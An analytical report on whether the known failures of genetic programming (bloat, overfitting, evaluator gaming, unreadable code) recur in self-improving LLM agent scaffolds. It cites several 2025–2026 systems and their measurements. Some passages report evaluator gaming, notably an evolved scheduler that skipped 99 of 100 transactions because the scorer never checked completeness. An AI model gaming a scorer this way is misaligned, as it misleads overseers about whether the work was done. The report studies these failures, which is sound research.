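# What the known failures of evolved programs predict for self-improving LLM agent scaffolds

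## Genetic programming and self-improving agent scaffolds

Genetic programming (GP) starts with a batch of random programs, runs and scores them, and breeds new programs from those that scored well. Alan Turing wrote of a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948. *Genetic Programming* (McDermott and O'Reilly, 2012) traces the idea from Turing through Cramer, who first bred tree-shaped programs in the 1980s, to John Koza, whose 1992 book gave the field its standard method. People who used GP kept running into the same problems. Programs grew longer with code that did nothing. They fitted their test cases instead of the task, or exploited faults in the scoring, and the ones that worked were often impossible to read.

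Since 2023, researchers have put large language models into loops similar to those of genetic programming (GP). These loops evolve the software around the model: its instructions, tools, memory and the code that connects them. In some of them, the agent rewrites its own software. Whether GP's known failures should recur in these systems depends on how closely the parts of the two loops match.

### One generation of genetic programming

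GP usually stores a program as a tree. The formula x + 1 is a tree with a plus sign at the root and two leaves, x and 1. Inner nodes are functions, and leaves are variables or constants, which GP papers call terminals. The language is normally a handful of operations picked for the problem. Breeding can put any piece of one tree anywhere in another, so every function has to accept whatever the nodes below it produce. GP systems therefore use "protected" division, which returns 1 when the divisor is zero instead of crashing.

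Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through an example small enough to follow by hand. The task is to find a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for x between −1 and 1. (Searching for a formula that fits given numbers goes by the name of symbolic regression.) Ideally the score would be the whole area between the candidate's curve and the target curve. In practice the system tries 21 values of x, from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and adds up the errors:

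$$\text{error}(p)=\sum_{x\in\{-1.0,\,-0.9,\,\dots,\,1.0\}}\left|\,p(x)-(x^2+x+1)\,\right|$$

Each of the 21 values is a fitness case, meaning one test input and its scoring. Lower scores are better, and zero is a perfect fit.

The population in the example has only four members. Random generation happened to produce these:

| Tree as stored | What it amounts to | Error |
|---|---|---|
| (x + 1) − 0 | x + 1 | 7.7 |
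| 1 + (x × x) | x² + 1 | 11.0 |
| 2 + 0 | 2 | 17.98 |
| x × (−1 − (−2)) | x | 28.7 |

Three of the four already contain an operation that does nothing: a subtraction of zero, an addition of zero, or a multiplication by one. This is neutral code, meaning that removing it leaves the score unchanged (GP papers often call it an "intron"). Here it appeared purely by chance, before any selection.

The next step is selection, which picks parents at random but favors better programs. Even the worst program can be picked, and the best may not be. Many GP systems use tournaments, which draw a few programs at random and make the best of them a parent. The example instead gives each program a chance in proportion to its fitness.

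The system then makes four children. One is an unchanged copy of x + 1. Another comes from applying subtree mutation to the tree 2 + 0. Subtree mutation picks a random point in a tree and replaces the subtree there with a randomly generated one. Here it replaces the 2 with x ÷ x. The resulting program equals 1 everywhere, and the error drops from 17.98 to 11.0.

The other two children come from subtree crossover, which replaces a random piece of one parent with a random piece of the other. Crossing x + 1 with x yields x, which is no better than the worst program in the first batch. Crossing 1 + (x × x) with (x + 1) − 0 replaces the left-hand x in the product with x + 1, giving 1 + ((x + 1) × x). This expands to x² + x + 1, which has an error of zero. The four children replace the four parents, and the run ends because this program's error is below the stopping threshold of 0.1.

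Poli and colleagues admit that the example is contrived and that a perfect answer after one generation is atypical. For real runs, they recommend a population of at least 500 over ten to fifty generations, with crossover traditionally producing about 90% of children. Real runs use the same mechanism, though, and two of its features matter for the rest of this report. The only feedback on each program was a single number, which didn't show why the program was wrong, and the crossover cut that solved the problem landed in the right place by luck.

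The other feature is running time, which is roughly the product of the number of runs, the generations, the population size, the average program size and the number of fitness cases. Longer programs and more thorough tests therefore both slow the search. Crossover can replace a small subtree with a large one, so trees could in theory grow forever. McDermott and O'Reilly note that GP systems set a hard cap on size or depth and typically reject children that exceed it.

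### What a scaffold is

A language model on its own turns text into more text. To make it an agent, someone has to write a program, called the scaffold, that selects what goes into each prompt, runs the tools the model requests, saves what may be useful later, and determines when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and Σ is the scaffold, divided into prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many papers call the scaffold a "harness".

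The scaffold can greatly affect how many tasks a model solves. TerminalBench-2 is a benchmark of 89 long tasks that an agent must carry out at a computer's command line. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports leaderboard figures in which Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 13.9% of these tasks in the OpenHands scaffold and 35.5% in the Goose scaffold. People wrote both scaffolds by hand, and an obvious next step is to use an automated search to write them instead.

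Scaffold evolution leaves θ alone and searches over Σ. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) states the aim compactly, with M for the fixed model and H for the scaffold:

$$\max_{H} J(M,H),\qquad J(M,H)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X},\;\tau\sim\pi_{M,H}(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,r(\tau,x)\,\right]$$

Here x is a task from the intended range 𝒳, τ is the full record of one attempt at it, and r is the score of that attempt. So J is the average score the agent would get over every task it might meet. Nobody can compute that average, so the search uses a finite list of tasks, the search set, much as 21 values of x stood in for a whole curve in the toy example. Unlike in the toy example, the attempt τ is partly random. The same scaffold can pass a task once and fail it the next time, so even the score on the search set is only an estimate.

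### The loop that evolves a scaffold

At the start of each round, the executor (the language model that does the tasks) attempts some or all of the search set inside the current scaffold. Each attempt leaves a trace of the prompts, the tool calls and their results, and the model's replies. The evaluator then scores each attempt. "Evaluator" here means the whole scoring procedure, including test code and any second model that acts as judge.

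The proposer, the language model that writes changes, reads the scores and traces, generates a possible explanation for what went wrong, and writes an edit. The edit might add a paragraph to a prompt, add a tool for searching files, or change the rule for when to retry. The system checks that the edited scaffold runs, scores it on the search set, and stores the result. Later edits start from the better candidates. When the budget runs out, a careful experimenter tests the best candidate on a held-out set of tasks whose scores never influenced the search.

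The largest mechanical difference from GP is that the proposer reads earlier attempts, and Lee and colleagues measured how much this helps. They ran their search on a text-classification problem, giving the proposer one of three levels of information. When it saw earlier code and scores but no traces, its candidates had a median accuracy of 34.6% and a best of 41.3%. Adding summaries written by a language model left the median almost unchanged at 34.9% and lowered the best to 38.7%. With the raw traces, the median was 50.0% and the best 56.7%. This is one ablation in one domain, but the gap is wide. A crossover operator in GP uses less information than any of these proposers, since it cuts and splices code without regard to what the code does.

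### From evolved prompts to agents that edit themselves

The systems differ mainly in how much of the scaffold the search can change. The narrowest, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), changes only prompts. It starts with a system of one or more model calls, each with a simple prompt. In every round, GEPA picks a candidate from its pool and runs it on a small batch of tasks. A language model then rewrites one prompt after seeing the current version, the traces, the scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as a compiler's error message. If the new candidate beats its parent on the same batch, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool; otherwise GEPA discards it. GEPA chooses parents from the candidates that score best on at least one task, whatever their average score.

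One prompt in that work grew from a single line, "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query," into a page of instructions with lessons from earlier failures and a worked example about the population of the Madeira archipelago. The model weights, control flow and tools stayed fixed. Average test scores across six benchmarks rose from 45.2 to 54.9 with the small open model Qwen3 8B, and from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 Mini.

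GEPA also has a crossover operator, Merge, which takes two lines of descent that improved different prompts and combines the better version of each prompt. Merge raised the average for GPT-4.1 Mini slightly, to 66.4, and lowered it for Qwen3 8B, to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the difference to timing and budget but leave the question open.

Meta-Harness, a system by Lee and colleagues, lets the search change the scaffold's code. Each candidate is a single Python file that builds prompts, retrieves information, manages memory and orders the steps. The search changes neither the executor's weights nor the proposer, a separate agent (Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.6). The proposer gets a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier candidate, and no rule determines which one it builds on. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round.

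A typical run evaluates about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds. Poli and colleagues' rule of thumb is that a GP run evaluates between 5,000 and 25,000 programs, so the scaffold search has to make far more progress per evaluation. On three text-classification datasets, the winning scaffold averaged 48.6% on test data that the search never used, against 40.9% for the best hand-designed scaffold. On TerminalBench-2, it reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. For that result, Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final measurement because they judged the benchmark too small to split. They checked for leaked task details by inspection and text matching instead.

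*MoMHa* (2026) reuses the Meta-Harness loop but limits the proposer to one structural change per round, chosen from a fixed list of types. This makes the proposer much closer to a GP operator. *MoMHa*'s score combines accuracy, safety and the number of tokens the agent uses.

In both GEPA and Meta-Harness, one piece of software improves another. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, dropped that division. Their agent writes code, and it is itself made of code, so improving the agent is one more coding job. In each round the best version so far looks through the archive of earlier versions and their results, chooses an improvement, and edits its own codebase. "Best" means the highest utility, a blend of benchmark score, cost and time:

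$$U=0.5\,p_{\text{score}}+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{cost}}}{\$10}\right)\right)+0.25\left(1-\min\left(1,\tfrac{p_{\text{time}}}{300\,\text{s}}\right)\right)$$

An attempt that runs out of time gets half its utility. The weights of the underlying models stay fixed, but the prompts, tools and sub-agents can be edited, and so can the overseer, a model that watches for runs that have gone off track.

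Over 15 rounds, at a cost of about $7,000, the share of tasks solved rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. The 50 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that asks for changes to real code repositories. The rise was uneven, with 47% solved in round 9 and 27% in round 13 before the peak in round 14. Robeyns and colleagues caution that much of the early gain came from faster file editing under a tight five-minute limit, which is a narrower achievement than it first appears. The same approach brought little improvement on mathematics and science questions that the underlying models already answered well.

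In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, each agent chosen as a parent edits its own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help, but it replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one plain coding agent that has two tools, one for running shell commands and one for editing files. Each round, it draws a parent from the archive, favoring agents with higher scores and fewer children. The parent studies its own logs, proposes one new feature, and implements it.

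The child then attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the strongest candidates get another 140. Of the children, 51.3% kept the basic ability to edit code, and only those entered the archive. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified tasks rose from 20% to 50%.

Zhang and colleagues also switched off parts of the design, which gives some evidence of what drives the gain. The search reached 23% without the archive, when each version edited the latest one. It reached 39% when the original agent did all the editing, and 39.7% when the top scorer was always chosen as parent, which they describe as the approach of Robeyns and colleagues. Three repeats of the full search on a second coding benchmark, Polyglot, had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, which is small compared with the gaps between these variants and the full search.

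"Self-editing" here means only that the scaffold edits itself. The model weights stayed fixed, and so did the code that maintains the archive and picks parents. On Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the edits and a different model, o3-mini, did the tasks.

Later work has moved that boundary outward. *Hyperagents* (2026) keeps the Darwin Gödel Machine's branching archive and makes the improvement procedure part of the editable program. Zhou (2026), in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, uses one fixed model to do the tasks, rewrite the scaffold, and rewrite the strategy for rewriting it. The model cannot change the code that runs the topmost layer, the evaluation signals, or the split between search and test tasks. On a set of text-based games, the method gained 39.3 percentage points in BabyAI, an environment of moderate difficulty, and nothing in NLE, which was beyond the fixed model's abilities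 regardless of the scaffold.

### How the parts correspond

| Part | Genetic programming | Scaffold evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A tree of functions and terminals | Prompts, tools, memory and control code around a fixed model |
| Variation operator | Random subtree crossover and mutation | An edit by a proposer that has read scores and traces |
| Fitness cases | Test inputs, such as 21 values of x | Benchmark tasks in the search set |
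| Selection | A lottery or tournament that favours better scores | Top utility (Self-Improving Coding Agent), weighted lottery (Darwin Gödel Machine), best on some task (GEPA), proposer's choice (Meta-Harness) |
| Archive | Usually the current population and the best program so far | Most or all working candidates, often with their traces |

GP researchers documented four failures of their loop, and each has a plausible counterpart in the right-hand column:

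- Bloat: programs grow without a matching gain in score.
- Overfitting: gains on the search set come from peculiarities of its cases and do not carry over to the intended task.
- Evaluator gaming: the score rises through a gap between what the evaluator measures and what its designers wanted, as happened in one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.
- Unreadability: the winning program works, and people cannot follow how.

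## What has to hold for findings about evolved programs to carry over

A failure known from GP should recur in scaffold evolution only if its cause is present there too. The case for expecting all four failures rests on five premises:

1. Candidates can grow almost without limit, and useless additions cost little score. This makes bloat possible.
2. The evaluator is a fixed, finite sample of tasks that the search uses again and again. This leads to overfitting.
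3. Selection sees only the score. A trick that any designer would reject on sight survives if it scores well, which is how evaluator gaming spreads.
4. The variation operator adds more readily than it removes. This pushes candidates towards bloat.
5. Nothing rewards readability, so nothing stops a winning candidate from becoming unreadable.

### How well the premises hold

Scaffold evolution's closest equivalent to GP's hard cap on tree size is the context window, the amount of text a language model can read at once. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) reran the Self-Improving Coding Agent with a budget of 800 task attempts, and after 360 attempts it repeatedly exceeded its model's context window. The agent can read the whole history of its run, so the growing record may have caused this as much as growing code did.

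Below that ceiling, extra material carries little or no penalty. The Self-Improving Coding Agent is unusual in having a utility formula that penalizes cost and time, and even there the penalty is small. A change that adds ten cents to every attempt lowers utility by 0.0025, while solving one more task out of 50 raises it by 0.01. The Darwin Gödel Machine selects parents at random, using weights that don't include size.

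The premise about reused tests holds more strongly than it did in GP, because scaffold scores are noisy as well as few. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, note that scaffold searches typically judge each candidate on about 100 questions, counting repeats. They looked closely at AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. Getting the standard deviation of a scaffold's score down to half a percentage point would take more than 60 attempts at each question, and published searches use three. Since the deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, three attempts leave it at roughly

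$$0.5\times\sqrt{60/3}\approx 2.2\ \text{points}.$$

If a search tries 50 equally good scaffolds with independent errors, the top scorer will score about 2.25 standard deviations, or 5 points, above its true level by luck alone.

Self-improving scaffolds mostly meet the condition that candidates are selected by score alone. The proposer reads far more than the score, and this affects what it writes next, but candidates are kept or discarded by score. Meta-Harness is a partial exception because its proposer picks which earlier candidate to build on and could pass over one that looks like a cheat.

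The theories of bloat in the next section address whether GP's own operators favor growth. For language models, there is direct evidence of a tendency to add rather than remove. An early study, *More is More* (2024), reported this tendency in most of the models it tested on most tasks, although GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to shorten summaries. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) compared code fixes by five models with the developers' own fixes for the same issues in SWE-bench Verified. On the 197 tasks that all five models solved, the models left in place, on average per task, between 28% and 35% of what the developers had deleted.

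The models edited the right file for over 92% of the deletions, but removed the exact line in only about half the cases. In 29% of passing fixes, the model kept the old code and put a condition or bypass around it. The median size of these fixes was 1.67 times that of the developer's fix.

Keeping a line that a developer deleted is not always a mistake, and ordinary tests seldom check whether it was removed. When Ebrahimi and colleagues added checks for removal to 34 tasks with heavy deletions, the success rate of four newer models fell from 63.2% to 41.9%. The tendency to avoid deletion seems to depend on training. Adding deletion examples amounting to 0.7% of the training tokens to a small model's post-training cut its deletion avoidance by 13.9 percentage points. The tendency also varies a lot between models. The guarded fixes were longer than the developer's in 98% of cases for GLM-4.6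 and in 33% for Claude Opus 4.5. So this premise holds for most current proposers, but it might not hold for one trained differently.

None of the scores described so far includes a term for readability, so the premise holds here. The prediction that evolved code will be hard to read is still weak for language models. GP's random subtrees came without sensible names or comments, but language models learned to program from code that people wrote for each other, and they supply both without being rewarded for it.

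### A proposer is not a blind mutator

Unlike GP's operators, a proposer reads the code, the traces and sometimes the evaluator, and it starts with a great deal of human knowledge. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) therefore treats language-model mutation and recombination as "learned proposal operators" rather than random perturbations. These differences are the main objection to the analogy. They are real, but not every one of them makes the failures less likely.

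Reading code should help most against bloat. A proposer can find and delete a function that nothing calls, while GP deletes it only by chance. Reading traces makes overfitting easier. When a scaffold fails a task, the trace shows the proposer the task's wording, the file names and the wrong answer, so it can write a rule for exactly that task in a single edit. In GP, a failed fitness case only adds a number to a sum. A proposer that can read the evaluator's code may also find a gap in it by searching, whereas GP needs a lucky mutation.

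Human knowledge lets the search start from a working agent with less junk in it than a batch of random program trees, but it also makes it hard to tell how much the search itself contributed. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs, on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. It reached its published result in all three runs with its default prompt, which contains expert hints, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The samples are tiny, but only the prompt differed between the two sets of runs.

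A scaffold search may score only 60 candidates, while a GP run scores up to 25,000, so the scaffold search has fewer chances to pick a fluke. But the smaller number of trials reduces the advantage from luck by less than half. If the candidates are equally good and the noise in their scores is normally distributed, the best of 60 scores on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 25,000 about 4.

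A search with fewer runs is less likely to find a rare exploit. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary systems on five tasks, with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each system on each task. One task was to schedule 100 transactions in each of three workloads. In two of its 40 runs, one system, AdaEvolve, found programs that scheduled one transaction per workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator never checked that the schedule was complete, and it gave the best of these programs about four times the highest earlier score. At that rate, a single run has a 5% chance of finding the exploit, and three runs have about a 15% chance. Budgets are growing, so searches will find rare exploits more often.

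A guided operator also searches differently. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, ran 15 models in the same evolutionary loop on eight tasks, including route planning, prompt writing and equation discovery, and collected about 72,000 candidates. The models that ended with the best scores made frequent small improvements and stayed near good solutions. How often a model set a new best predicted its final score, and explained about twice as much of the variation as the model's ability to solve the task without any search. The novelty of its candidates did not predict its final score. The models are old by now (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro among them), and newer ones may search differently. If the pattern holds, frequent small gains improve scores but also carry a risk, because peculiarities of the search set have many chances to influence the run, particularly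 when each gain is smaller than the noise.

### What the edits do in practice

Most of the points above are inferred from how these searches work. The most detailed record of what the searches do comes from *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026). Its dataset, EvoTrace, contains 121 runs of four frameworks: GEPA, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve (an open-source counterpart to Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve) and EvoX, which also adapts its search strategy during a run. The 16 tasks are six mathematical problems in Python and ten AtCoder contest problems in C++. Five language models wrote the edits. Each run lasted 100 iterations, and together the runs produced 10,672 programs from 18,400 model calls. Each run evolves a program that solves one problem, so EvoTrace is evidence about the operator and the loop, and only indirectly about agents.

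The programs did not grow much. In the mathematical runs, the best program ended at a median of 1.33 times the length of the starting program, with 1.70 times as many numeric constants. The contest programs started long and stayed about the same length. Useless code probably had little chance to accumulate because few edits separated the best program from its starting point. The median was six edits in mathematics and four in the contest problems, because most iterations went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

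Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort every edit into one or more of nine types. One of the authors labeled 200 edits blind as a check, and the agreement was good overall (a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The most common type was a change to numeric settings. Other types were more likely to raise the score, as measured by the odds ratio, which compares the odds of a gain for edits with a given label and edits without it:

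| Type of edit | Edits | Odds ratio for a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or removing an external library | 104 | 3.58 |
| Same behavior at lower computing cost | 464 | 1.61 |
| Replacing a core part of the algorithm | 1,075 | 1.55 |

The library figure is the least reliable because it rests on the fewest edits and on the only label that failed the human check. Tuning is still worthwhile, since it was 1.32 times as common among edits that set a new best score as among edits in general. Some edits did remove code, including one that cut the whole final phase of an optimization routine, retuned a few constants in the same step, and raised the score.

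The searches often restored lines they had deleted. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched a line that the same lineage had deleted earlier, typically five iterations before. This share rose during 118 of the 121 runs. In one run, the search changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988, then restored the original line, removed it and restored it again. The main text describes all these lines as byte-identical, but according to the appendix, the 30% figure also counts lines that differ only in their numbers and changes to comments or spacing. The share of exact reversals is therefore probably below 30%. Even so, a proposer that reads its parent's code evidently lacks a record of what earlier programs in the lineage tried.

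To find out how much of a breakthrough was luck, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 edits that had set a new best and sent each edit's prompt to a model ten more times. The replies almost always ran but almost never matched the original program. In the median case, they recovered 76% of its score. The context given to the model therefore accounts for a good part of the gain, and the winning program is one draw from a range of programs the model could have written. Choosing the best draw lets noise and the quirks of the search set influence which program wins.

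They also took 36 programs from the middle of runs, froze their structure and tuned only the numbers. They used Bayesian optimization, which chooses the next settings to try based on the results so far, with 24 evaluations per program. Tuning improved 22 of the 36. They compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the full run, and 13 matched or beat it. In a problem about placing points so that no three form a small triangle, the full run had reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. On the mathematical tasks, then, the structure added by later iterations was mostly unnecessary for the score, which is close to the definition of bloat even though the growth was modest.

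The contest problems can be used to test for overfitting, because a public score guides the search and AtCoder keeps a private set of tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 pairings of framework and problem on the private tests. Their counts add up to nine pairings that improved on both scores, nine that lost private rating while their public score rose, and twelve that did not change on the private tests. Several of the losses were trivial, as small as one rating point, but three ranged from 489 to 1,995 points. The problem predicted overfitting better than the framework did, although on one problem OpenEvolve gained 1,606 private points and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610.

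### Repeated edits without selection

In EvoTrace, selection and variation act together. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) separated them by removing selection in *Mutation Without Variation*. They gave a language model a small program for steering an agent around a grid, asked for a mutated version, accepted any valid result, and repeated this 300 times. They counted distinct programs and distinct "skeletons", meaning the program's control structure with the actions, directions and tests blanked out. For comparison, they ran GP's ordinary subtree mutation on the same starting programs, with a cap on tree depth.

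GP's chains visited about 270 different programs and 143 skeletons in 300 steps. The language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, was run for 150 chains with 50 wordings of the instruction, and 87% of those chains visited fewer than 20 skeletons. Many ended up alternating between two programs, similar to the way the cooling rate kept returning in EvoTrace.

The prompt's wording had a large effect that was hard to predict. The instruction "Generate a program with a small mutation applied" produced an average of 1.7 skeletons over 30 chains, while asking for "exploratory modifications" produced 140, about as many as GP. Results varied just as widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only one skeleton in its worst chain, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning turned on produced up to 225.

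This makes one route to bloat less likely. Random operators explore a huge space of programs, including many long and pointless ones, whereas most of the chains here kept returning to a few familiar forms. The drawback is a narrower search than GP's operators provide. Gurkan and colleagues used one tiny language, measured form rather than behavior, and ran each combination of model and prompt only once in the comparison of models. It is not known whether a proposer editing a large codebase would also keep returning to a few forms.

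### Whether the loop is evolution at all

If a language model can write a good program straight away, the evolutionary loop may add little, and lessons from evolution may not apply. Gideoni and colleagues tested this with two deliberately simple methods, neither of which uses scores to choose parents. Random sampling asks the model for many programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch.

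On nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per method per problem, random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and sequential sampling did so on six. ShinkaEvolve was run only once per problem, so these counts could easily shift by one or two. Both simple methods also beat it on eight of ten contest problems. Changing how a problem was formulated mattered more than changing the search method. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated one of the mathematical problems, all three methods improved its bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482, whereas the original search had improved it only from 0.3523 to 0.3521.

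They ran the same comparison on scaffolds for AIME questions, with GPT-4.1 Nano as the executor, testing random sampling of 50 scaffolds against ShinkaEvolve and ADAS, an earlier system for designing agents. They then evaluated each method's winning scaffold ten more times. The chance that a run of ShinkaEvolve's scaffold would beat a run of the randomly sampled one was 0.49. Both did worse than asking the model the same question several times and taking the most common answer, which requires no search. This result is a reason not to assume that evolution is responsible for whatever a loop produces.

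How to divide a budget turns out to matter as well. Let f be the score of a candidate, k the number of separate runs and t the number of iterations in each. The result of the whole effort is

$$\mathcal{B}_k(t)=\max_{1\le i\le k}\;\max_{1\le s\le t} f(x_{i,s}),$$

where x with subscripts i and s is the candidate that run i produced at iteration s. Independent sampling is the extreme with many runs of one step each, and a single long evolutionary run is the opposite extreme. *Evolution or Illusion?* maps the ground between them and finds no split that works everywhere. Rankings of the evolutionary systems also changed with the budget. On a task of planning data transfers, called Cloudcast, EvoX came last of three with one run and first with forty. Most published comparisons use between one and three.

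Comparing methods by number of candidates also favors evolution because an evolutionary prompt includes the parent program and part of the archive, which makes it longer than a bare request for a solution. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* that one evolved candidate used as many tokens as 5.7 independent samples on average. They then gave both methods the same number of tokens and excluded programs that had exploited the scoring. Under these conditions, evolution with GPT-5 Mini led by 5% or less in 12 of 15 pairings of system and task. In the other three, all on the triangle problem, it led by 23% to 28%.

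That result may understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison stopped when the pool of independent samples ran out, and by then sampling had leveled off while evolution was still improving. The advantage also depends on the model. On Cloudcast, evolution beat sampling by 53% to 59% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but there was almost no difference with GPT-5 Mini. So inheritance can help a lot or hardly at all, depending on the pairing of model and task. The ablations of the Darwin Gödel Machine do not show how much inheritance helps agents that edit themselves, because every variant still inherited code.

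How well the analogy with GP holds depends on the failure. Bloat needs inheritance, because useless code accumulates by passing from parent to child, so a search that amounts to repeated sampling should not bloat much. Overfitting and evaluator gaming require only that someone keep the top scorer on a flawed or finite evaluator. In the AIME experiment, the scaffold from random sampling lost more than 10 points between the search questions and the test questions, as did the evolved ones. The test year was probably harder, but majority voting lost only about 5 points.

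### When the improver is inherited

In GP, the code that performs crossover stays fixed for the whole run. An agent that edits itself passes on to its child both its ability to do tasks and its ability to write the next edit, but the benchmark measures only the first. The Darwin Gödel Machine is designed on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing itself, because editing one's own code is a coding task. *Hyperagents* points out that recursive improvement then depends on the two abilities staying aligned, which is unlikely for an agent whose task is something other than coding.

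Wang and colleagues tested the assumption on coding agents, where it should be safest. They borrowed the word "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. After each search had finished, they looked up the best pass rate that any descendant of an agent had achieved, leaving out the agent itself:

$$\text{best}(a)=\max_{a'\in C(a)\setminus\{a\}}\frac{n_{\text{success}}(a')}{n_{\text{success}}(a')+n_{\text{failure}}(a')}$$

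Here C(a) is the clade of agent a, and the n's count the tasks that an agent passed and failed. If a good score means a good improver, the agent's own score should predict this number well. The correlations, where 1 would be perfect prediction, were these:

| What serves as the predictor | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Own score, in the Self-Improving Coding Agent's search | 0.444 | 0.274 |
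| Own score, in the Darwin Gödel Machine's search | 0.285 | 0.383 |
| Pooled results of the clade, in the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search | 0.778 | 0.626 |

Squaring the correlations in the first two rows shows that an agent's own score accounted for between 8% and 20% of the variation in how well its descendants did. Noisy scores lower such correlations, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. But both searches also give high scorers more children, and therefore more chances at a high maximum, which biases the correlations upward.

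The third row is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues built on this finding. It rates a potential parent by the pooled pass rate of its whole clade. This gives more children to mediocre agents with successful descendants and fewer to high scorers whose descendants stagnate. For the table, they excluded the agent's own results and the branch containing the best descendant, since including them would have given away the answer. The figures weight agents by the number of evaluations behind each prediction. Without the weights, the advantage on SWE-bench Verified is smaller, at 0.512 against 0.444 and 0.406.

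Starting from an agent that solved 40% of the 60 tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for the Self-Improving Coding Agent. It beat the runner-up by only two tasks, but the difference in computing time is clearer, at 517 processor-hours against 1,231. In a longer search on all 500 tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark not used in the search, the evolved agent solved 40.1% and the agent it started from solved 34.8%, so a good part of the gain carried over.

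An inherited improver makes the failures harder to catch in time. An edit that raises the score today but clutters the agent's code can make every later edit worse, and the damage won't affect selection until the descendants fail. Wang and colleagues found one form of clutter when they read the patches by hand. Many agents saved a diff of their latest edit, with added lines marked by a plus and removed lines by a minus, in a file inside their own codebase. The next edit changed that file, so the next diff included changes to the previous diff, and some lines came to start with several plus and minus signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that this history may help an agent plan ahead, though they describe parsing it by hand as "mind-bending".

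## Code bloat

In a typical GP run, the average program stays about the same size for some generations and then grows quickly, while scores hardly improve. Researchers noticed this pattern, called bloat, in the early 1990s. Poli and colleagues stress that growth alone is not bloat, because some growth is useful. The shortest tree that computes the toy target x² + x + 1 has seven nodes, so a population of three-node trees has to grow before it can solve the problem.

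Neutral code and bloat often occur together, but neutral code is part of a single program, whereas bloat is a trend over a run. The first batch in the toy example contained neutral code before any program had grown. *Controlling Bloat* (Silva, 2008) distinguishes two kinds of neutral code. Inviable code, such as the bracket in 0 × (x + 3), cannot affect the result, whatever replaces it. Unoptimized code is a long way of writing something short, like the x − x in x + (x − x). Removing it doesn't change the output, but altering it can. In this example, changing the inner minus to a plus triples the output.

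Poli and colleagues wrote in 2008 that the field still had no single accepted theory of why programs bloat. Only some of the rival explanations depend on crossover, and whether one does largely determines whether it can apply to language models.

### Explanations that depend on crossover

Crossover usually makes a program worse, and the theory of protection against crossover holds that programs bloat because inviable code shields them from this damage. Suppose two programs have the same ten working nodes, and one also carries 30 nodes of inviable code. If every node is equally likely to be the cutting point, crossover always hits working code in the smaller program but only one time in four in the larger one. The larger program therefore has many more children that behave exactly as it does. Late in a run, when improvements are rare, a child that matches a good parent beats most of its competitors,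 so padded programs spread.

Terence Soule and James Foster tested the protection theory with a crossover that kept a child only if it scored strictly better than its parent, and otherwise put the parent back. Padding has no protective value under this rule, and programs grew far less. Sean Luke objected that reinserting so many parents might only have delayed the growth. Silva also describes a more direct test, in which Luke barred crossover from cutting inside inviable code. The amount of inviable code fell, but the trees kept growing because unoptimized code took its place, so protection can explain only part of the growth. Langdon, Soule and colleagues (1999) also tested the theory in *The Evolution of Size and Shape* and found it incomplete.

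Soule then relaxed the rule to also keep children that scored the same as their parents. Programs grew substantially again, though less than with ordinary crossover. Neither rule lets a harmful change through, so Soule proposed a second cause, removal bias.

In a tree, inviable code usually sits in small branches near the bottom. Nothing in such a branch affects the result, so a swap there leaves the score unchanged, however large the inserted piece is. The swap can remove only what the branch contains, so a branch of five nodes can lose at most five but can gain fifty. The children that keep their parent's score are therefore larger than the parent on average.

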